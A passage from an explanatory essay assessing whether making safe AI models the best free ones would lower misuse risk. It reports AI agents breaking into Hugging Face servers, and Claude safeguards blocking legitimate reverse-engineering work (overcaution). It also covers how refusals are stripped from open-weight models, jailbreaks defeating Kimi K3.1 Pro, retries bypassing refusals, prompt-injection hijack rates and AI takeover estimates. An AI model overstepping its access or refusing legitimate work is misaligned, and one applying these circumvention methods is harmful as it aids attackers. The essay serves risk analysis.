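# Do safe, freely available AI models restrain the most dangerous users?

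## What is the crowding-out strategy, and whom must it reach?

The crowding-out strategy is a proposal for limiting the harm that people do with artificial intelligence. Developers who care about safety would make the safest AI models also the most capable free ones, so that less safe models lose users, builders and funding. The proposal concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, which increasingly carry out long tasks on their own. Much of what these models can do also helps attackers. For example, a model that finds security holes for a network's owner can find them for a thief. Whether the strategy lowers that danger depends a good deal on who uses the safe model, because the people most likely to cause grave harm are few and have their own reasons to use other models.

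### Open weights, hosting and safeguards

A language model consists mainly of its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts until the output is useful. An open-weight model has weights that the developer publishes, so anyone can download it, run it privately and alter it. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) distinguishes this from "open source", which in science and software also means public code and methods. Many developers who call a model open publish the weights but not the training data. Publishing the weights is enough to make the release permanent, because the developer cannot recall copies that others have already downloaded.

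Users send requests to a hosted model on the provider's computers, so the provider can log use, block requests and close accounts. In a 2026 example from CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, found people using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, then banned and reported accounts. It could do so partly because Claude runs on systems that Anthropic oversees. The Chinese developer Z.ai runs its GLM-5.2 as a service but also publishes the weights, and The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* points out that the service's protections vanish once someone runs the weights on their own hardware. "Free" can mean that a hosted chatbot costs nothing to use or that an open-weight model costs nothing to obtain, though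 somebody has to pay for the machine that runs the open-weight model.

Safeguards are measures that make a model withhold harmful help. Developers can train the model to refuse, filter its training data so that it learns little about subjects such as dangerous pathogens, or add separate software that screens requests and answers. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the screening software. Trained refusals are part of the weights, but people can remove them with little effort. Restoring knowledge that was filtered out of the training data is harder.

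The default is the model a person uses unchanged because it is the best, cheapest and easiest to get.

### The argument and its authors

Set out in steps, the strategy rests on three premises:

1. Most people use the best free model they can get.
2. If that model is safe, most use of AI is safe.
3. Less safe models then lose users, the builders who would have improved them, and the money that would have paid for their successors.

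If all three hold, a developer can reduce the use of dangerous models by giving away a safe and very good one. The argument has no standard statement, but several parts of it have been published. The closest official version comes from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* lists ways to manage open-weight risk, including removing a harmful system from download sites and replacing it with a safer version so that it becomes obsolete sooner. This is crowding out on a small scale, because one developer is replacing its own product.

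A reader of Interconnects, a newsletter that covers open models, applied the idea to a whole national industry, arguing that American developers of open models should set themselves apart from Chinese ones through safety. The reader thought the market would probably reward them if they could combine strong safeguards with good performance. The newsletter's author agreed that trust was valuable but was unsure of the rest, replying that companies seemed likely to scale back safety after the success of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, that "safety" could equally mean a model that does not censor, and that social media had moved in the opposite direction.

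Flat refusals may push people into repeated adversarial attempts or onto less restricted platforms, according to *Oyster-I* (2025), a paper on training models to guide users instead of merely turning them away. For the strategy to work, then, a safe default has to stay useful, including to people whose honest work looks suspicious. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, had such work blocked in July 2026 after AI agents from OpenAI broke into its servers. Safeguards on advanced Claude models mistook its investigators' reverse engineering for an attack and blocked it, CBS News reports, so the company finished the work with open-weight models.

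Most of the public debate over open weights is about whether to allow them, not about the crowding-out strategy. In a July 2026 letter, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights, arguing that defenders need models as good as the attackers'. Anthropic did not sign. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, it declared support for open models that lack dangerous capabilities, in a statement the blog calls ambiguous. Safety-minded people who see some good in open release often have in mind benefits that don't require the safest model to win the market. *When is it important that open weight models aren't released*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, credits open models with helping outside researchers study AI and making the public more aware of what it can do, and weighs these benefits against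 the drawbacks.

### What the evidence says about the premises

There is decent evidence that businesses choose capable models that are cheap. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) cites an estimate by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz that about 80 percent of startups using open models depend on Chinese ones. Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* reports that the bank Revolut cut its coding costs by 90 percent when it moved 2,000 engineers to Chinese open-weight models. It also reports that nearly six in ten senior executives in a Capgemini survey plan to use more such models over the next year. Downloads also shift quickly to newer models. Özcan and colleagues found that five of the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face in July 2025 were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old.

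The same evidence casts doubt on the third premise. Revolut's engineers had been using Claude and OpenAI's Codex, hosted products whose providers can watch for misuse, and they left to save money. If users choose models on price and capability, they will choose a safe model only while it is also the best value, and its developer has to keep spending to maintain that lead.

People who want the harmful help are harder to move to a safer model. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, observed that when a developer fixes a flaw in an open model, malicious users have an incentive not to adopt the fix. They were writing about patches, but the reasoning also applies to a safer successor. The successor is a better tool for most users, but a worse one for someone who valued the old model because it would help with an attack, unless the gain in skill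 makes up for the refusals.

### Why the idea appeals as models need less computing power

Governments can restrict the sale of advanced chips, which restrains people who need many of them. Fewer people need that many as developers learn to get the same ability from smaller models. The reader on Interconnects expected more capable models to keep getting smaller, and saw this as a growing risk. Seger and colleagues had already expected in 2023 that running and adapting models would require less expertise and computing power.

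Prohibition also looks weak because it would be hard to enforce. Semafor's *It's time to learn to live with open-source AI* argues that enforcing a ban on Chinese open models is futile, and *Open-Source AI Undermines Traditional AI Safety Approach*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the trend toward open release unstoppable. These are opinions, and a determined government might prove them wrong. But they explain the appeal of the crowding-out strategy, which needs nobody's permission. A developer publishes a better free model, and people switch to it because it is better, even in countries that would never sign a treaty or police downloads.

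The leading free models are still large, however. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*), and few hobbyists own a machine that could run it. Interconnects found this size somewhat reassuring, because if huge models run only on large serving systems, the companies operating them can add a content filter. That reassurance weakens as models shrink, and it also becomes cheaper to run an altered copy at home or to train a rival. The trend that makes crowding out attractive therefore also helps people escape it.

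### The actors and their choices

Six kinds of actor matter for the strategy. Hobbyists run models out of curiosity or for private projects. Startups build products on them and answer to customers. Criminals want money and will pay for tools that help them make it. Terrorist groups have a political aim and some organization. Lone attackers plan violence without colleagues to supply the skills they lack. State programs (intelligence services, militaries, weapons laboratories) can draw on public budgets and trained staff.

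Any of them can do one of four things:

- **Keep the default**, with whatever safeguards it came with.
- **Pick another model**, perhaps one that refuses less.
- **Use a stripped copy**, an open-weight model whose trained refusals someone has removed. Sellers and sharers also call these "uncensored" or "abliterated".
- **Train a model** of their own, which has no safeguards unless the builder adds them.

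People can use a stripped copy without having the skill to make one. CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face by searching for "abliterated", and Peter Garraghan, founder of the security firm Mindgard, told the broadcaster that every open-weight model has such a version. Some users lose the default safeguards without meaning to. Startups often fine-tune a model, which means training it a little further on their own data. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which harmless-looking changes of this kind weakened the safety training and standard tests often missed the damage.

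For the strategy to work, a startup therefore has to find the safe model good enough to build on and leave its safeguards intact. But a lone attacker would have to stay with a model that refuses to help, even though a search would turn up thousands of others that might help.

### Does a safe default exist today?

By 2026 the free models were good enough to serve as a default. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on hacking tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. The two free models were also cheaper to run. At advertised prices, one long simulated attack cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Safeguards barely interfered with the testing. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused, but the testers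 got past this by retrying a few times.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers to test which requests it refuses. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes it as probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 cyber requests with a plainly malicious or unauthorized purpose, even when CAISI added publicly known jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat refusals). It refused none of ten tasks that called for building a working exploit step by step. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. Part of the gap with the American models arose because CAISI tested them with filters running outside the model.

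The Next Web, citing TechCrunch, reports that in tests by SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive-cyber or dual-use-biology tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark. Z.ai had published no safety framework for GLM-5.2. SaferAI's cyber results are starker than CAISI's, but the two are probably compatible. CAISI interprets its results as showing that GLM-5.2 refuses requests that state bad intent but helps with much the same work when the intent is left unstated, as an attacker could easily do.

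Kimi K3 followed in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test on a simulated corporate network, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, against 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models, which ran without their outside filters. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, on a network with no active defenders. In a separate test on 41 flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing on the target, while the strongest models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or offensive operations, so the model's limited skill is what held back a would-be attacker in these tests. Moonshot then published the weights, as TechInformed's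 *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms.

Both companies became more careful within months. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls. Z.ai then released them under a permissive license. Moonshot went further with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and removed hacking material from the later stages of training. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the released version scored 81.0 percent on the company's own test of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, down from 90.5 percent for a version without these measures. The drop was small, and Maier noted that outsiders could not check the launch figures until Moonshot released the weights, which it promised to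 do by November 4.

Closed models still do better on the whole in safety comparisons across the field. The security company Gray Swan began publishing a tracker of such tests in December 2026. One test measures how often hidden instructions in a document or web page take over a model that is working for someone. Within 15 attacks, they took over Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon 2.3 percent of the time and Nvidia's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3 percent of the time, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. This weakness endangers the honest user, so startups have a selfish reason to want it fixed. They have much less reason to care whether the model would help a stranger attack someone else, but the strategy also requires a default model that refuses such help.

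Kimi K3.1 Pro comes close to being safe, at least when users ask for harmful help directly. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) asked it outright for help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks, and it complied 0.3 percent of the time. But a simple, reusable trick defeated its refusals in every area of harm they tested.

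## When does wide use of a safe default lower total risk?

Suppose a developer closed the remaining gaps in a model like Kimi K3.1 Pro and gave away a model that was safer and more capable than its rivals. Most people would probably use it. Total risk, the expected harm summed over all actors, might still fall only slightly, because the few people who avoid the safe model could cause most of the harm.

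### A simple calculation

Sort everyone who uses AI into classes of similar people. Four numbers describe each class:

- *n* is the number of actors in it.
- *h* is the harm one member can be expected to do in a year with an unrestricted model.
- *k* is the share of members who keep the default.
- *e* is the share of a keeper's harm that the safeguards prevent.

With unrestricted models, a class does n·h of harm a year. If a share k of its members keep a safe default, the safeguards prevent n·h·k·e of it. The fall in total risk is the harm prevented across all classes, divided by the harm they would otherwise have done:

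reduction = Σ(n·h·k·e) ÷ Σ(n·h)

A class therefore counts in proportion to the harm it does, whatever its share of the users. Some of the harm in h is harm the person could do with a search engine or with no help at all. A refusal can prevent only the uplift, which is the harm the model adds, so e cannot exceed the uplift's share of h. If uplift accounts for a third of what a fraudster steals, e is at most a third, even if the model refuses every request.

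This invented example has three classes of actors. In the class of 1,000,000, 95 percent keep the default. Half do in the class of 10,000, and a tenth do in the class of 100. In every class, the safeguards prevent 80 percent of the harm that actors who keep the default would otherwise cause, which is a generous assumption. Overall, 955,010 of the 1,010,100 actors, or 94.5 percent, keep the default.

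In the first version, harm is like fraud. People in the small class do more of it than ordinary people, but no one person does a great deal. The unit of harm is arbitrary.

| Members (n) | Share who keep the default (k) | Harm per member (h) | Total harm (n·h) | Harm prevented (n·h·k·e) | Harm by those who leave (n·h·(1−k)) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 0.95 | 0.001 | 1,000 | 760 | 50 |
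| 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 400 | 500 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 2 | 200 | 16 | 180 |
| **Sum** | | | **2,200** | **1,176** | **730** |

Total risk falls by 53 percent (1,176 ÷ 2,200). In the second version, the harm resembles a mass-casualty attack, which very few people would or could carry out.

| Members (n) | Share who keep the default (k) | Harm per member (h) | Total harm (n·h) | Harm prevented (n·h·k·e) | Harm by those who leave (n·h·(1−k)) |
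|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 0.95 | 0.00001 | 10 | 7.6 | 0.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.001 | 10 | 4 | 5 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 10 | 1,000 | 80 | 900 |
| **Sum** | | | **1,020** | **91.6** | **905.5** |

The reduction is now 91.6 ÷ 1,020, or 9 percent, even though the same number of people use the safe model. If the remaining 50,000 members of the largest class also switched to the safe model, the reduction would rise only from 8.98 to 9.02 percent, whereas ten more members of the smallest class switching would raise it to 16.8 percent.

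Even this calculation may overstate how much the default lowers risk, because it assumes that the people who keep the default are as dangerous as the rest of their class. If the ten people in the hundred who keep it are the least competent or least determined, the safeguards prevent less harm than the table shows.

Which version is more realistic depends on how hard the attack is. *Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) compares the biological risk from many poorly resourced actors with the risk from a few powerful ones. Sandberg and Nelson treated an attack as a chain of independent steps and assumed that a few actors have a great deal of power while most have little. They found that an attack would probably come from a powerful actor, even though weak ones are far more numerous. But with fewer steps in the chain, weak actors quickly become the more likely source. An AI model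 that helped a novice complete some of the steps would presumably also shift harm toward the larger, weaker classes. That would help the strategy only if would-be attackers in those classes keep the safe default as readily as the harmless users do.

### When the release does more harm than good

So far the calculation assumes that people who leave the default are no more dangerous than before. But when the default is an open-weight model, its release also hands them a better model to strip. Suppose the release makes the people who leave more harmful by a fraction *g*. The gain disappears when the added harm equals the harm prevented:

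g = Σ(n·h·k·e) ÷ Σ(n·h·(1−k))

In the fraud version, this is 1,176 ÷ 730, or about 1.61, so those who leave would have to become about 161 percent more harmful before the release increased total harm. In the mass-casualty version, it is 91.6 ÷ 905.5, so an increase of about 10 percent is enough. The same release could therefore reduce fraud but raise the risk of a mass-casualty attack.

A hosted default should have a smaller g, since users never get the weights and so can't strip the safeguards from them. A rival could still copy some of its ability by training another model on its outputs, which is called distillation.

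### Which of these numbers has anyone measured?

Developers often don't specify which attackers they are worried about. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) found that assumptions about attackers are usually unstated or poorly grounded, and proposed describing attackers by their technical skill, subject knowledge, organization, infrastructure, money and time. Without such a description, n has no clear meaning, because it isn't clear which people to count.

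Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, made careful guesses at n and h for one narrow threat, lone attackers and very small groups who engineer a virus to start an epidemic. Righetti divided people into three classes, with about 150,000 who have doctorates in laboratory biology, 20 million who have a bachelor's degree in science or engineering, and 200 million others. Righetti guessed that 20 percent of the first class, 1 percent of the second and 0.1 percent of the third could make a virus in a laboratory, and that fewer than one in a million people in any class would try in a given year.

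On these figures, the yearly chance of such an epidemic is 0.15 percent, with 2,000 expected deaths. If AI systems could coach people through the laboratory work and help plan the attack, the chance would rise to 1.0 percent and expected deaths to 14,000, with a 90 percent interval of 1,200 to 305,000. Six subject experts and five skilled forecasters who reviewed the work gave a median estimate of 8,000. Their agreement is only modest support because they were responding to Righetti's own analysis.

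The nearest thing to an estimate of e comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), a survey of 46 experts and 22 top forecasters. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 percent. That estimate rose to 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, then fell back to 0.4 percent with countermeasures. The countermeasures therefore cut the risk by about two-thirds, but they included keeping the weights closed and requiring companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders, so we cannot tell from this how much an open model's refusals would achieve alone.

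Direct tests could narrow the range for e, but developers rarely run suitable ones. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between 2025 and April 2026. Only one met all four standards the paper proposes for evaluating open weights, and most met none.

No one appears to have estimated k or g for criminals, terrorists or state programs, even by survey. In the mass-casualty version, whether the release helps at all depends on those two numbers.

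### Three routes to lower risk

The calculation covers only one way a safe default can lower risk, which is by keeping people from doing harm with a less safe model. A safe default might also reduce the supply of less safe models or prevent accidents by well-meaning users.

Whether a safe default keeps people from using riskier models depends on what they know and how easily they can switch. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, studied the reverse situation, in which a company weakens its safeguards because a competitor already offers an equally capable model with weaker ones. The total risk of misuse stays the same only if bad actors know about the competitor's model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both. Williams and colleagues doubted all three conditions. The first two doubts favor a safe default. Some bad actors will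 stay with a famous model because they haven't heard of a riskier one, or because they don't want the trouble of moving from a hosted chatbot to a model they must run themselves.

Their third doubt is that a person can use the safe default for nearly all of a project and take the one step it refuses to a model stripped of its safeguards. Using both may do more harm than using either alone. Most surveys of use would count this person as having kept the safe default, but its safeguards prevent little of the harm. Researchers have to measure how often people give up after a refusal instead of switching to a stripped model.

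The strategy's third premise is that wide use of a safe model reduces the supply of unsafe ones. This might well work against companies with large training budgets, which need users and investors. It fails against models whose refusals have been removed if those models are made from the safe model, because whoever removes the refusals doesn't have to pay for the expensive training.

*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the security company 10a Labs, traced the origins of models on Hugging Face that had been stripped of their refusals, along with the compressed copies that others make so the models run on ordinary computers. Western models were the source of 57 percent, mostly Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and the models of the French company Mistral. Chinese models were the source of 38 percent, mostly Alibaba's Qwen. Whatever refusals the developers had trained into these models did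 not stop people from making uncensored versions.

People who strip safeguards from models seem to prefer popular ones. Chinese models' share of new stripped-model repositories rose from 1 percent in early 2024 to 55 percent in the second quarter of 2025, and 10a Labs attributed the choice of Qwen mainly to its wide use. This evidence suggests that a safe model that won the whole market would also become the main source of stripped models. The old stripped models would remain available too, because other people repackage each one 2.4 times on average and keep the copies under separate accounts, where they survive if the original is removed.

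Reducing the supply of unsafe models could still work if the safe model's safeguards were hard to remove, or if the model lacked the dangerous knowledge in the first place, since a copy without safeguards would lack it too.

Wide use of a safe default is much more likely to lower total risk by preventing accidents. Williams and colleagues expect harms such as bad health advice, or help with a suicide attempt, to grow with the number of people exposed to a risky model. If all the users in the invented example were equally likely to suffer or cause an accident, and the default prevented 80 percent of accidents among its users, accidents would fall by 76 percent. These users aren't trying to get around the safeguards, and most would welcome them. But a model that refuses criminals well can still give an honest user bad advice or obey instructions hidden in a web page, so preventing accidents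 requires different safety work.

### Compared with what? The marginal-risk framework

The size of g depends on what the people who leave could already get. If they had an equally good unrestricted model before the release, a new one to strip adds little. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, built a framework around this comparison. They define marginal risk as the additional risk that society bears because of open models, relative to closed models, older technology or some other reference point. To assess it for a given misuse, an analyst should:

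1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Establish how much of this risk exists without open models.
3. Describe the defenses that exist already.
4. Produce evidence of what open models add.
5. Judge how easily new or improved defenses could deal with the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete. They considered the studies insufficient on their own to show that open models had made society less safe, but did not call them wrong. In their own preliminary analysis, they judged the marginal risk low for automated discovery of software vulnerabilities, because attackers had long had other automated tools, defenders could use the models too, and there was no known case of attackers succeeding with an open model. They judged the marginal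 risk considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Anyone could adapt an open image model to depict a particular person, and some of these models ran on a phone.

The first judgment, made in February 2024, now looks weak. It depended on defenders keeping better access to the best tools, but free models are now only months behind the best closed models on hacking tasks. The concern about images has held up. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) that modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

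OpenAI made such a comparison before it published its gpt-oss models. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) compares them with closed models and with three open models that were already available, from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. OpenAI gave the difference between its new models and existing ones more weight than in earlier releases because it could do little to limit risks after publication. Zhang reports that on a biology test of practical know-how and troubleshooting, the larger gpt-oss model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and other leading open models did about as well. OpenAI still concluded that the release could add some new biological capability.

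*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most evaluations still don't systematically compare a model with what is already available. It also warns that a comparison on release day cannot establish how much harm later modifications will do. It recommends the most intensive testing for open models that surpass the most capable closed models.

That advice shows a tension in the crowding-out strategy. The default has to be better than its rivals, or people won't switch to it. But the better it is, the more a malicious user gains by stripping its safeguards, compared with stripping those of the models already available. A developer who only matches the best existing open model keeps g low but gives people little reason to switch.

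Developers can also abuse the choice of baseline. They can compare a new model with the world before modern AI or with the riskiest model already released. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* points out that if everyone chooses the second baseline, each release can look acceptable while the total risk climbs to a dangerous level. The forum post *marginal risk is bs* argues that normalizing marginal-risk reasoning amounts to accepting unacceptable risks. It adds that with only three to ten frontier developers, one developer's share of the danger is never very small. These are fair objections to using marginal risk to justify a release, but weaker objections to measuring it, since anyone who wants to limit the total risk still has to know what each release contributes.

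Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledged that their framework provides no way to weigh marginal risk against the benefits of openness and cannot cover dangers nobody has thought of.

### An attempt to count lives

In *When is it important that open weight models aren't released*, Ryan Greenblatt tried to weigh the two. He wrote it soon after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make biological weapons. Greenblatt compared a world where models with that ability are released with open weights to one with no such open models and good safeguards on the closed ones.

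Greenblatt put the expected toll at about 100,000 deaths a year, with a lot of uncertainty. Most of these came from a small added chance, somewhat above 0.1 percent a year, of a pandemic like COVID-19, which he said killed about 30 million people. A 0.1 percent chance would give only 30,000 expected deaths a year, so reaching 100,000 requires either a chance about three times as high or some weight on worse pandemics. He did stress that a few extreme outcomes dominate the expected toll. Valuing a life at $1 million to $10 million, he estimated the damage at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year and doubted that the ordinary economic benefits of open weights were as large.

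Righetti's figures imply about 12,000 additional deaths a year from AI coaching, roughly an eighth of Greenblatt's estimate. Righetti gives a higher chance of an epidemic than Greenblatt does, but puts the deaths from one at 2.5 million rather than Greenblatt's 30 million. Righetti also considers only attacks by lone individuals and very small groups, and does not specifically estimate the effect of open weights.

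Greenblatt did not estimate how many lives open models would save. He believes they reduce the risk of AI systems escaping human control by helping outside research and raising public awareness. He put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30 percent and expected fatalities, from takeover and other causes, at perhaps 20 percent of humanity, or 1.6 billion of about eight billion people. Reducing those expected deaths by one part in 16,000 would offset one year's 100,000 deaths from open models. This is why he could think the benefits were probably larger than the harm, even though he called the harm a "large tax in blood" and declined to campaign for such releases. His view would change once open models could greatly speed up AI research or survive and copy themselves without human help.

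The answer depends almost entirely on whether open weights reduce the risk of takeover at all. One commenter saw little sign that safety researchers used DeepSeek's large open models and thought they mostly worked with small ones, which are less dangerous to release. Greenblatt agreed that the benefit was quite uncertain. Another commenter disputed the estimated harm, noting that terrorists have many cheap ways to do enormous damage and rarely try them. Greenblatt accepted that there are few potential bioterrorists, but replied that a handful of slightly competent attempts would be enough to support probabilities as low as his.

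None of this is an estimate for the crowding-out strategy, in which the open model would have safeguards. The closest measure he suggests is for developers to filter virology out of the training data. He guessed that this might cut the risk by only a factor of two or three, because a terrorist could train the material back in. That would reduce his figure to roughly 33,000 to 50,000 expected deaths a year.

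### Gaps in the evidence about who uses what

To estimate k better, researchers would need to know which models dangerous people use. They have five main sources of data on this, and each is incomplete in a different way.

Providers of hosted models publish reports on the misuse they detect, but these cover only their own accounts, and no equivalent record exists for open-weight models. Someone who abandons a crime and someone who leaves Claude for a model with its safeguards removed both disappear from Anthropic's records, so a fall in detected misuse could reflect either.

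Repository counts measure the supply of stripped models, which can change separately from their use. 10a Labs found that new applications built on stripped models increased sharply in mid-2025, months before the surge in the number of models. It counted 12,360 repositories connected with removing safeguards, of which only 3,471 held original stripped models. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of stripped models in cybercrime, found 11,598 of them on Hugging Face, with an average of 15,461 downloads each. One model had more than 2.5 million downloads, so the average describes few of the others, and a download might come from a criminal, a student or an automated script.

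Internet scans come closer to measuring use. Many people run open models through programs such as Ollama, and some leave their machines open to outside connections, so researchers can find them and list the installed models. But this list doesn't show what the owner wants the models for. Scans also miss laptops and anything behind a properly configured firewall, and the most dangerous users are likely to keep their models where scans can't find them.

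Studies of underground markets record what sellers advertise to criminals. Buyers' complaints and prices give some idea of demand, but the advertisements are poor evidence of what a product contains. Kapoor and colleagues found dark-web tools that supposedly detected vulnerabilities automatically, but they could not tell whether the tools used open models. People who download a model with its safeguards removed for free do not appear in these markets as customers.

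Unlike the other sources, court cases can provide a named person, a known intention and sometimes the conversations with the model. But they come late, often when the model is out of date. They include only people who were caught and charged, and they may not mention the use of AI if it isn't needed to prove the crime. The staff of a foreign state's weapons program will seldom appear in court.

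## How hard is it to remove the safeguards from a free model?

Removing a model's trained refusals now takes little money or skill. A free model would therefore probably have to rely more on lacking dangerous knowledge than on refusing requests to stay safe once anyone can download it.

### What does it cost to remove refusals?

People remove a model's safeguards either by training it a little further on examples of compliance or by editing the weights that make it refuse. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) describes two earlier experiments that show how little the further training can require. In one, a team spent less than $200 to remove most of the safety training from a model with 70 billion parameters. In the other, researchers used 100 hand-picked examples and about an hour on a consumer graphics card to make Meta's Llama 2 comply with nearly every unsafe request it had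 refused. Neither model lost much of its performance on general tests.

Removal has since become easier. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report from May 2026, describes software that can do the work automatically in a few minutes. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that the job used to require a senior data scientist at a leading laboratory, but now anyone with internet access and a $400 laptop can do it. A laptop at that price could handle only a small model. Schwartz also has some reason to stress the danger, because his company does safety testing for AI developers. But the growth in supply suggests that he is right about the trend.

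In 2024, Hugging Face listed about 600 "abliterated" models, whose safeguards had been removed by editing their weights. By May 2026 it listed more than 6,000, according to WXXI News. The National Counterterrorism Innovation, Technology, and Education Center (NCITE), a research consortium at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, found that these models now outnumber those stripped of safeguards in other ways. *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (Casper, 2025) reported about 7,000 models in November 2025, but that count also included models labeled "uncensored". All these figures count listings, including repackaged copies.

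### What does a stripped model gain and lose?

Sokhansanj collected 8,608 Hugging Face repositories, from 1,303 accounts, whose names, tags or descriptions suggested that someone had weakened the safeguards. The search ended in September 2025. Its keywords included "roleplay", so the collection probably contains some models adapted for fiction. The repositories had about 43 million recorded downloads in total, only slightly more than one popular small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

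Sokhansanj then gave unsafe prompts to 20 of the modified models and five unmodified ones. The prompts covered subjects such as election disinformation, fraud and violence. Another language model graded the answers, with some checking by hand, and the study counted nonsense and error messages as refusals. On average, the unmodified models complied with 18.8 percent of the requests and the modified models with 74.1 percent. Compliance rose most for harmful instructions, such as writing a phishing script, from almost nothing to more than 75 percent.

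These averages come from two different groups of models, so they do not show how much each model changed. One of the five unmodified models, a small one from DeepSeek, already complied with 41 percent of the requests. The modified models also produced somewhat more errors. Sokhansanj took the small increase as a sign that a model can be made compliant without losing ability, but the test used only unsafe prompts, so it did not measure how well the models do other work.

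In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tampered with 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters in nine ways, tuning each attack to each model. They counted an attack as successful only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They rated the harmfulness of the model's answers from 0 to 1, based on whether it complied and how specific and convincing the answers were. For every model, at least one attack raised this rating above 0.74. For models with seven or eight billion parameters and no special defenses, the most effective attacks raised it to between 0.86 and 0.90.

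When Hossain and colleagues dropped the limit on lost ability and looked only for the most harmful-seeming answers, one attack reduced Qwen3-8B's score on the ability test from 59 to 18 percent. A clumsy attempt can therefore produce a model that complies with any request but has lost much of its ability. People can avoid this by testing their results.

Two of the nine kinds of tampering used only harmless training data, and they also made the models more compliant. This supports Özcan and colleagues' warning that startups can unintentionally weaken a model's safeguards.

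A model stripped of its safeguards may also encourage users as well as comply with their requests. Samuel Hunter, NCITE's director of academic research, told NPR that the encouragement worried him most. In demonstrations, some models responded to the idea of building a bomb with cheerful approval.

### Does size protect the largest models?

Larger models do not seem to keep their refusals any better. Sokhansanj found no clear relationship between a stripped model's size and its compliance, and a model with 14 billion parameters ranked fourth of the 20. Hossain and colleagues ran a few preliminary tests on larger models using the same kind of attack. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters reached a harmfulness rating of 0.86, compared with 0.81 for its 8-billion version, and a Llama model with 70 billion parameters reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the smaller Llama. These models are all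 far smaller than Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, so the tests are only indirect evidence about it.

A model's size limits who can run a copy with the safeguards removed. The most common size in Sokhansanj's collection was about 8 billion parameters. A model of that size takes up roughly 16 gigabytes and fits on a mid-range graphics card. At the same numerical precision, Kimi K3 would take up about 5,600 gigabytes, or 1,400 if compressed to a quarter of that size. To run it, an amateur would have to rent several powerful servers or find a company willing to host a stripped copy. Either would cost money and probably create a customer record, but neither would require Moonshot's permission.

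This barrier may not last. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI warned that even small open models might reach the level it classes as high risk if progress continued at a similar pace.

### How much more could a well-funded attacker get?

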